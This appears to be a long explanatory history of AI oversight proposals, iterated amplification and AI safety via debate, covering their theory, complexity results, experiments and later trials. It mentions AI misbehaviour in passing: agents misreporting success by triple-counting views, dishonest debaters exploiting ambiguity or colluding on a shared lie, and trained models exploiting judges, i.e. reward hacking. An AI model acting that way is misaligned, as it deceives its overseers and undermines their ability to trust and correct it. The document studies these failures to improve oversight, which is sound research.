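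In the first round of training, A(0) is no help, so H can answer only easy questions, such as what a similar tram line cost to build. A(1) learns to answer these. In the second round, H uses A(1) to compare total costs, and A(2) learns to make that comparison in one step. In the third round, H uses A(2) to choose between the designs.

If every round worked perfectly, A(7) would answer as well as a tree of people seven levels deep. With ten subquestions per person, that tree contains 1,111,111 people. But each training answer requires only one person, who makes ten calls to a model.

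The process still has to be efficient enough to compete with ordinary training. In March 2017 Christiano said he would be happy with an overhead of about 20 per cent. Half of this would go to learning the reward and making the agent robust, and half to the amplified overseer. The overseer might need 1,000 times the resources to run that the agent does, but it would judge only one in 10,000 of the agent's attempts. He thought there was as much as a 50 per cent chance that the strategy could eventually train harmless agents that matched the best of one common kind of reinforcement learner.

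### What each round must preserve

Each round has to make the model more capable, although distillation loses some of what amplification gains. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares this to two steps forward and one step back. The new model should be stronger than the last one but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it, so that system can still check its work.

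Mistakes can build up in the tree. Ought points out that a wrong answer in the middle can spoil everything above it if the people who receive it are not careful. Suppose each person asks three subquestions and needs all the replies to be right. A tree with three levels has 13 people, and if each is 99 per cent reliable, the final answer is right about 88 per cent of the time. A tree with seven levels has 1,093 people, and the chance that none of them makes a mistake is about one in 59,000.

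This calculation is pessimistic because people can notice wrong replies and ask again. One remedy in the FAQ is reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. A majority vote works well for interactive proofs because every repetition uses fresh random questions. It helps much less with copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

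Each round must also preserve good intent, but a system can go wrong even when every part is trying to help. In the FAQ's example, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents decides that more views would help. A second group pursues views without knowing why they matter, and reports success after counting every view three times.

A long chain of delegation can distort the original instructions in a similar way. Christiano therefore hoped to preserve something simpler than a full understanding of what the operator wants, which he called corrigibility. A corrigible assistant is cautious about whether it is helping and asks when it is unsure. He expected corrigibility to strengthen itself, because a cautious assistant would try to find its own faults. The FAQ acknowledges that this is an intuition and that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about the whole plan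 if it were wrong.

The plan also includes occasional random audits, in which the amplified system examines the new model's reasoning in great detail and severely punishes any sign of deception. The audits require models to explain their reasoning truthfully and in terms the auditor can follow, which the FAQ describes as a major unsolved problem. Christiano had warned in 2017 that a small chance of bad behaviour might grow exponentially from round to round.

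### What a tree of people could compute

Amplification has a close counterpart in complexity theory. If H is a polynomial-time algorithm, a tree of polynomial depth can solve the problems in PSPACE, by the argument in *Alternation* (1981). However, HCH has no depth limit, and the people in it might exchange more than short messages, both of which affect what it can solve.

Christiano argued more generally that repeating an amplification procedure leads, under some simple assumptions, to a limit very similar to HCH. However often the procedure is repeated, it therefore cannot do anything that this limit cannot. Hubinger worked out the complexity classes in two posts in July 2020, assuming that H reliably solves any problem in P and that training finds a model with the lowest possible loss.

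His first post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, showed that weak HCH, in which people exchange only plain text of polynomial length, can solve every problem in PSPACE. Each person receives the complete memory of a computer, carries out one step, and passes the new memory to the next person. This works as long as the memory is small enough for one person to copy.

The second post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, removed that limit. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and such a computation may fill an exponentially large memory. Each person in the new tree answers only a short question about the computation, such as what state the computer is in after step 1,000,000,000,000, or what symbol is stored a certain distance from its current position. They can answer from a few similar facts about the previous step. The questions stay short because a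 number around a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write.

This agrees with a theorem Chandra and colleagues proved in 1981, that alternating machines with polynomial memory, which may branch to exponential depth, solve exactly the problems in EXP. But a training loop that adds one level per round would need exponentially many rounds to imitate Hubinger's tree, so the result describes the ideal of endless training better than any model someone might train.

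Strong HCH, another of Christiano's ideas, also lets people send follow-up messages to someone they have already consulted and pass pointers, which are labels that stand for data of any size. Ought illustrates the need for pointers with the example of sorting a list of a million items. Nobody in the tree could read the whole list in the 15 minutes Ought allows each person. With pointers, a person can hand each half of the list to somebody else without looking at it, then ask others to merge the two sorted halves.

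Hubinger used pointers to store a computer's memory as a chain of cells, each linked to its neighbours. A person needs to read only the current cell, so the memory can grow without limit. He concluded that strong HCH reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in finite time, however long.

These results have little bearing on real systems. Hubinger stressed that a person using the tree would not necessarily be able to verify its answer, which is guaranteed to be right only if training has found the optimal model. A commenter on the first post argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, none can be the optimal model. Safety arguments that assume an optimal model would then not apply to the models people can build.

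### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a very similar loop in AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a 1,600-step search through possible continuations. It then trains the network to predict the move the search will choose. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

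*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which Christiano posted on 19 October 2017, treats AlphaGo Zero's search as amplification and the training of its network as distillation. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published the same basic method in 2017 as expert iteration. Christiano did not take the loop of amplification and distillation from either project, since his bootstrapping post predated AlphaGo Zero by almost three years and ALBA predated it by more than a year.

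This does not show that they took it from him. Christiano and colleagues themselves compare expert iteration to an update rule in Q-learning, an established form of reinforcement learning, and to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. They claim a narrower novelty, that amplification has no outside standard to aim for. The search in Go has one because the rules determine who won, whereas the only standard in amplification is how H splits questions and combines the answers.

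### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought this difference was dangerous. On 16 March 2018 he wrote a long critique, later published with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts might not be well-meaning as a whole, and that Christiano had to explain what else would make the whole system well-meaning.

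Yudkowsky used a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so that people outside receive sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky supposed that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person does not. If the room then orders a meal, the person's own taste in food doesn't affect what arrives. Similarly, kind people who each carry out one small step of a computation cannot steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

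Yudkowsky also asked how such a system could invent something that none of its members understood. He imagined people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day is over. He could not see how they would discover Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a more intelligent program. In that case, their good intentions would not carry over to the program.

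Christiano had described nearly the same difficulty in October 2016. His example was a textbook on general relativity written by people who have never encountered calculus and work for only one day each. He said it sounded hard to spread the understanding over many people who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

In his replies, he denied relying on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that aligned agents could jointly run a harmful optimiser, which would put researchers "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about whether people can decompose intellectual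 work, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

The two also discussed imitation, which Yudkowsky found promising because a perfect copy of a good person would have no hidden purposes. By contrast, someone who trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily check that it solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as making the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. However, an AI that imitated people perfectly would need all their abilities and more, so it would already be dangerous. An imperfect imitation might contain harmful differences that nobody could detect.

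Christiano accepted that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to deal with hidden purposes through informed oversight by a smarter agent and through methods for preventing rare but terrible failures. If either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He also agreed that a scheme would be useless if it made an AI a million times slower, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule the scheme out.

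Christiano answered the charge that he had assumed good intent would simply carry over, but he did not meet Yudkowsky's demand for a complete scheme, because his replies relied on solutions to two other hard problems. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach did not work in its current state, although he remained excited by Christiano's thinking.

### The 2018 experiments

That October, Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. In each, the model received a large set of facts, such as a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and answered questions about it. A short program stood in for H. It could split a question and look up single facts, and those lookups always returned correct answers.

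| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Ask about half as many rounds, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
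| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find where a card ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program first queries the model for the card's position after six. It queries the model again for where six more shuffles would take the card from there, then looks up the effect of the last shuffle. The model's answers are guesses at first, but the program can work out two or three shuffles from lookups alone, so the model learns those first. The program can then use the model's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63.

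A second neural network learned to imitate how the program split questions and took over most of its work. The researchers would use the same method to reduce the work for a real person. The second network answered questions with the main model's help, and the main model learned from those answers. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew towards 64 as the main model reached 85 per cent accuracy on its training answers.

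The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question. Amplification solved all five tasks, was at worst modestly slower, and needed about twice as much computation per question. But it made only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. A person might be able to answer thousands of questions about how to split a problem, but not millions about its solution.

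Errors passed from one level to the next. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct replies at once. The model was less accurate still at that same depth, because it was imitating the amplified system. The losses were small enough for training to succeed, though the deepest questions in the shuffling task needed only about five halvings.

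The experiments therefore showed that the loop can be stable and efficient when somebody already knows a good way to split the problem. The researchers wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The program that split the problems never made mistakes and had no values to pass on, so the experiments could not test whether the loop preserves good intent. Yudkowsky's objection was about problems for which nobody has such a program.

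The paper's reference list includes AlphaGo Zero, expert iteration and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but neither Christiano's blog posts nor any work on interactive proofs. The list is therefore a misleading guide to where amplification came from, since Christiano had described the central procedure on his blog more than two years earlier.

### Book summaries and later uses

OpenAI tried decomposition with real people in 2021, when a team that included Christiano and Jan Leike trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of individual passages, so they could judge each step without reading the whole book.

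About 5 per cent of the resulting summaries were as good as those that people had written. Many of the others read like lists of events. This was a much more realistic test than the 2018 puzzles, but a fixed procedure split each book, so nobody had to work out how to divide it. The method also has a weakness with detective stories. A remark in the second chapter may seem too trivial to include in that chapter's summary, so it is missing when the last chapter reveals its importance.

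By 2025 researchers were also using decomposition to get more work out of language models, rather than to supervise them. Models perform worse as their input grows longer, so developers divide a long task among several agents. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the number of agents needed for three kinds of problem: keeping track of a changing state, recalling a fact, and following a chain of linked facts. The last resembles a task that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, in which their model followed links from point to point in a network. But splitting a task among agents is not enough for a person to know whether the agents' answer is right or whether they meant to help.

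Bootstrapping remains a central feature of the safety plans of both Anthropic and DeepMind, which calls its version "amplified oversight", according to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay expresses doubt that companies will spend the necessary resources on bootstrapping when the time comes.

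## AI safety via debate, 2018

Amplification depends on a person thinking of the right subquestions. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which looks for the weakest point in the first system's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), five months before the amplification experiments came out. They hoped a person could judge an argument between two systems even when unable to judge either system's answer alone.

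### The game

Irving and colleagues call the two AI systems Alice and Bob. A debate has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side wins the other loses. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". A reward model can learn to predict the verdicts, so people need to judge only some debates. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate, because the agents should have learned to open with answers they can defend.

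Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge should not end the debate as soon as they feel sure, because stopping after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

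The vacation debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so it never covers the beaches, the prices or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is still evidence about which move is best. The same idea can handle answers too long for the judge to read. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving imagined two agents that each write a 300-page book. If one hides a malicious argument in the middle, the other only has to point to that passage.

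All of this depends on the paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. If it does, the best strategy for both agents should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training would find this strategy and produce agents about as capable as those trained without any safety measures.

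### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues explained what debate might add by matching training methods to complexity classes. They modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the AI systems unlimited computing power.

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers and a model learns to reproduce them, so the human judge has to be able to answer the question alone. This corresponds to the complexity class P. Reinforcement learning corresponds to NP, because the judge only has to recognise a good result. For example, most people can't do a backflip, but they can tell whether a robot has done one.

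If the solution has a flaw the judge would miss, a second agent, Bob, can point it out. The question is then whether Alice has a proposal that survives every objection Bob could raise. Bob's objection may also have a flaw, which Alice can point out in turn, and each further statement takes the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE.

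The proof is short because it relies mostly on a result in Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, which shows how to turn any problem in PSPACE into a statement of the form "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂, and so on, such that the judge accepts". Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob chooses the "for every" moves.

If the statement is true, Alice has a first move that leaves it true whatever Bob replies. She has another such move after each reply, until the judge accepts the statement. If the statement is false, Bob has a reply to each of Alice's moves that keeps it false, and the judge rejects it. The side with the right answer therefore wins if it plays perfectly.

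This shows that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues wrote the result as DEBATE = PSPACE, which also requires that debate can solve no problem outside PSPACE. They did not prove this second claim, but it follows from the same argument as for the game between the organiser and the saboteur.

The theorem depends on a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A debate of 20 moves with two options each has about a million possible endings. A judge who is wrong about one ending in 1,000 is wrong about roughly 1,000 of them, and a strong dishonest debater will try to reach one. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They took from it the hope that the judge's limits need not limit the AI.

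### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small example of their method, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. Bob picks the half where her number is wrong, and she must split that half the same way.

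| Split | Range in dispute | Alice's claim for the lower half | Alice's claim for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15, with 7 primes | 0 to 7: 4 primes | 8 to 15: 3 primes | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 8 to 15, with 3 primes | 8 to 11: 1 prime | 12 to 15: 2 primes | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 12 to 15, with 2 primes | 12 to 13: 1 prime | 14 to 15: 1 prime | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 14 to 15, with 1 prime | 14: not prime | 15: prime | 15 |

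The judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one of them is always wrong and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had said six and given the true count for each half, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

In a debate over how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would need only 100 splits, some additions and one primality test. The debaters would need much more computation, because Bob can find the false half only if he knows the true counts, and the fastest counting method the paper cites takes about 10¹⁵ steps at this size.

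### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw all of it. The researchers limited the judge's view to simulate a judge less intelligent than the debaters.

The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. They then had an honest player argue for the true digit and a liar argue for another, taking turns to reveal one pixel at a time. They repeated the experiment with four pixels.

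| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie not fixed in advance | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the honest player's two or three pixels had to rule out nine wrong digits at once. When the liar did have to name a digit, the honest player could choose pixels to rule out that digit. If the liar claimed that a 5 was a 6, the honest player could show part of the 5 where a 6 is usually blank.

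The improvement from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent came from letting the players choose the pixels, not from the commitment rule giving the judge an easier choice. The researchers played nine games for each image, one for every possible lie, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. With a fixed set of random pixels, the true digit would beat all nine lies only if it was already the judge's first choice among the ten digits, so the two figures are comparable.

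The players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search, so the experiment did not test whether training makes agents honest. The liar also could not alter pixels, whereas a liar in a real debate can invent facts. The liar did best by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, perhaps because the honest player could not show a black pixel where an 8 or a 9 would have had ink.

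The team also played an informal game in which two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could say anything but reveal only one pixel. In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving reported that the honest player tended to win. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, which was fairer to the liar because detailed lies are hard to invent.

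### Where the idea came from

"AI safety via debate" explains how the idea arose: "we found debate while trying to better understand amplification". It also relates the two through PSPACE, with debate as the game and amplification as the tree of subquestions.

Irving gave more detail in the 2019 podcast. He had been discussing amplification with Christiano and worried that splitting up questions would be too inefficient to compete with less safe methods. He had also considered training an AI to explain its answers. If people found the explanations hard to follow, another AI could explain them, but this process had no obvious end.

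AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, suggested a solution. It had shown that machine learning could be very good at zero-sum games, and having one module look for flaws in an answer and the next look for flaws in that criticism creates such a game.

Irving also thought an opponent could notice things that a person would overlook. In his example, people split up the question of whether to hire someone. None of them wants to discriminate, but none thinks to ask whether the name on the CV has influenced them, so the bias affects every part of the answer. In a debate, the other agent can point out the bias. Debate can also be much shorter than amplification. Amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, whereas in a debate one agent names a destination and the other only has to name a better one.

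"AI safety via debate" takes its complexity theory from research on alternation, not interactive proofs. In the May version, Irving and colleagues cite Sipser for the theorem and a 1987 paper for counting primes. They do not mention interactive proofs or the "debate systems" that Condon and colleagues described in 1993, and neither topic appears in the references. The October version corrects the number of Sipser's theorem but does not add any of this work. OpenAI's blog post does not mention interactive proofs either. It compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and to programs that learn by playing against themselves.

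In *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from 24 April 2019, Irving (2019) noted that interactive proofs could let one agent reach PSPACE, through the theorem IP = PSPACE, and two agents reach NEXP. He preferred not to use these results because their proofs rely on what he called "nasty finite field constructions", and an AI that plays well on reasonable Go boards would play badly on boards scrambled by the algebra. He wanted analogies that still hold when the parties can consult a black box, as the argument from alternation does.

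The slides show that Irving knew these theorems within a year of the paper and had a technical reason to avoid them, but not whether he had that reason in mind when he devised the game. On the available evidence, debate began as a variation on amplification, which Christiano had developed on his blog, and AlphaGo was a second inspiration. The theorem explained how powerful the game could be, but nothing suggests that Irving derived the game from it.

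### Debate and the two teams

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* credits the 2018 paper with presenting the idea first. But Christiano, one of the paper's authors, had already proposed a similar contest between two teams in *Adversarial collaboration*.

His suggestion that teams of machines might share a mental state reappears in the paper. Irving and colleagues proposed giving each agent the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob might see that Alice was lying but be unable to prove it to a judge who could not read her activations. Irving later proposed combining debate with methods for interpreting neural networks, so that Bob could point to the activations that revealed the lie.

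Debate also gives both agents the same job, instead of pairing a proposer with a smarter critic. One network can play both sides so that neither is stronger. Debate has no ties, but an agent can argue that the question is too hard to settle, and wins if the other cannot show otherwise.

The biggest addition that "AI safety via debate" made to the two-team post was an argument about what a weak judge could achieve. The post did not address how complicated a plan could be before the employer lost track of the argument. In the 2018 game, each statement narrows the dispute, so a judge who can check one small step can settle a question that depends on exponentially many such steps.

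Even the procedure for counting primes is almost the same as the one for the dispute about North American trees in Christiano's earlier post on wagers. The 2018 paper turned the example into a theorem with explicit assumptions, and added an experiment and a plan for training the debaters through self-play. It cites none of Christiano's blog posts.

### What could go wrong

Irving and colleagues devoted a long part of the paper to reasons to doubt that debate would work, many of which concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so a debater may win by opening with a popular falsehood. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, or training people to judge. They thought there was probably a threshold of ability above which debate works well, but did not know whether people were above it. In 2019, Irving described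 the idea of a threshold as mostly an educated guess.

A judge may also be able to decide a debate without understanding its subject. Suppose Alice claims that a long mathematical proof contains an error, and the dispute narrows to one inference. Both agents accept that every forgetful functor is unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues admitted that this would leave readers uneasy, because someone might slip in a step that only looks logical.

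Many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence rather than one decisive point, and debate handles these badly. In his slides, Irving gave the example of estimating the average height of everyone on Earth. If the judge can check only individual people, a debate that keeps halving a population of 7 billion takes about 33 splits. A random check is much quicker. Alice states an average, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of the difference between her answer and that person's height. If three people are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 metres tall, her expected penalty is about 0.007 for saying 1.6 and 0.017 for saying 1.7, so she does best by reporting the true average. Irving had no similar solution for an expert's hunch that it will rain tomorrow.

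Randomness is also a problem for the halving method. Suppose a simulation includes 20 tosses of a fair coin and Alice reports 20 heads. Bob cannot object to any single toss, since heads is as likely as tails, but the chance of 20 heads in a row is only about one in a million.

The debaters may not meet the theorem's assumptions. Irving discussed a case in which Alice claims that there are no black swans because Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he could search the whole world, and the judge may not know how capable he is. Training two copies of the same agent does not help, because finding a black swan can be harder than denying that one exists. A related difficulty, the obfuscated argument, later led theorists to revise the game.

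Debate training might not settle on honesty. Two honest agents might forget how to expose lies because they never see any, and one could then start lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues were also uneasy about training powerful AI systems to be convincing. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but the agents could then agree on the same lie, whereas the zero-sum rule gives each a reason to expose the other.

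### Trials with people and models up to 2024

Irving wanted to test these worries in experiments with people before AI systems were able to debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called on researchers in psychology, economics, law and other fields to help design the experiments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the next few years as mixed. Experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the verdicts.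 But Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

Several of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. Consultancy is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, so the judges become less accurate as the consultants improve. In another study it describes, the strongest alternative to debate was showing the judge separate arguments from two consultants. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals that the 2018 theory depends on.

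Debate worked best in these early trials when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The MNIST experiment had also given the debaters extra information, as a substitute for greater intelligence. A debater can easily expose a lie by quoting a text hidden from the judge, but may have no comparable evidence to show if its only advantage is better reasoning.

### Trials since 2025

More recently, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with different prior beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. After debates, the human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and language models playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent.

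Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither of which had a hidden text to quote, argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy did not improve it. This is evidence that argument can correct a mistaken belief, which many had doubted in 2018. But the judges had only two options, so 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers asked about a related subtopic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from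 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which supports one of the remedies Irving and colleagues had suggested.

The results for AI judges were less encouraging. In one setup, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case among themselves, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. The results from similar judges suggest that truth does not always have the advantage, though they concern discussion among judges, not debaters.

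*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks can give one side an advantage even when the right answer is known. The researchers first screened the debates with a language model and kept only those where the trick had moved the model's verdict in the intended direction. The experiment therefore cannot show how often such tricks would work in ordinary debates.

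In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that more capable judges did better at debate, while dishonest debaters gained nothing from greater general ability. The 2018 proposal would predict this, since a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. But they assumed that both debaters would argue against each other.

An adversary may not always be necessary. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work together to resolve their disagreement before a weaker model judges. The collaborative procedure was more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions. The experiments did not include models trained for a long time to win the judge's approval, which is the situation the zero-sum rule is meant for.

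Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates single answers. Under the ordinary method, the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the trained model learned to exploit the judge. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there for many training steps, though below what training on known correct answers achieved. The researchers did not know whether the benefit would carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

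These trials support the claim that an opponent can help a weaker judge, at least in some settings. They provide little evidence about PSPACE, because the theorem depends on long debates. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 splits, while Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Irving said that models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

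## How complexity theorists revised debate after 2018

The theorem in *AI safety via debate* assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and that the judge never made a mistake. Over the next eight years, researchers replaced these assumptions with weaker ones. The first revisions came from watching people debate, and complexity theorists then built on them.

### The 2019 trials and cross-examination

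In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team that included Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and Irving held debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. A judge who found the question confusing heard one debater defend the right answer and the other defend a wrong one.

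In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or change the subject. The team therefore introduced rounds, each ending with the choice of one disputed claim as the sole topic of the next, much as in the 2018 theorem.

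The dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second claim, Alice replies that "between" includes 5, so the two are 5 and 7. If Bob objects that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that "between" excludes 5. Each claim is true on some reading, but no single reading supports her total. In the physics debates, dishonest debaters did the same with "the iceberg's displacement", which could mean the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and the air trapped in it.

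Bob could ask Alice what she means, but she would choose her answer to suit whichever claim he was attacking. The team's solution was cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice saved when she made the claim. That copy doesn't know what he will attack. If it excludes 5, Bob attacks the count of two, and if it includes 5, he attacks the addition. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily copy an AI system. For human debaters, the team considered replaying the debate from an earlier point or bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

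Cross-examination also made the game more powerful in theory. In the 2018 game, the judge has to read descriptions of a computation's state, so the state must be short, which limits debate to PSPACE. If the state is too long for the judge to read, Alice can describe the halfway state only vaguely. Her description may fit both a state that follows from the start and a different state that leads to the end, so Bob cannot say which half is false.

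With cross-examination, Bob can ask saved copies of Alice for any single symbol of any state. Their answers cannot depend on how the debate goes later, so in effect Alice must fix an exponentially long table in advance. Bob finds a false step in the table, and the judge reads only the few symbols involved. Barnes and colleagues concluded that debate with this rule reaches the class NEXP, as two-prover interactive proofs do.

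Both methods question a party who has not heard the rest of the conversation. But Barnes and colleagues credited their rule to a conversation with Chelsea Voss, and the only paper in their footnotes is *AI safety via debate*. They also worried about training, because the rule rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, even though all of them are the same model. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies at which training could settle.

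### Obfuscated arguments

One remaining problem appeared in a debate where Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

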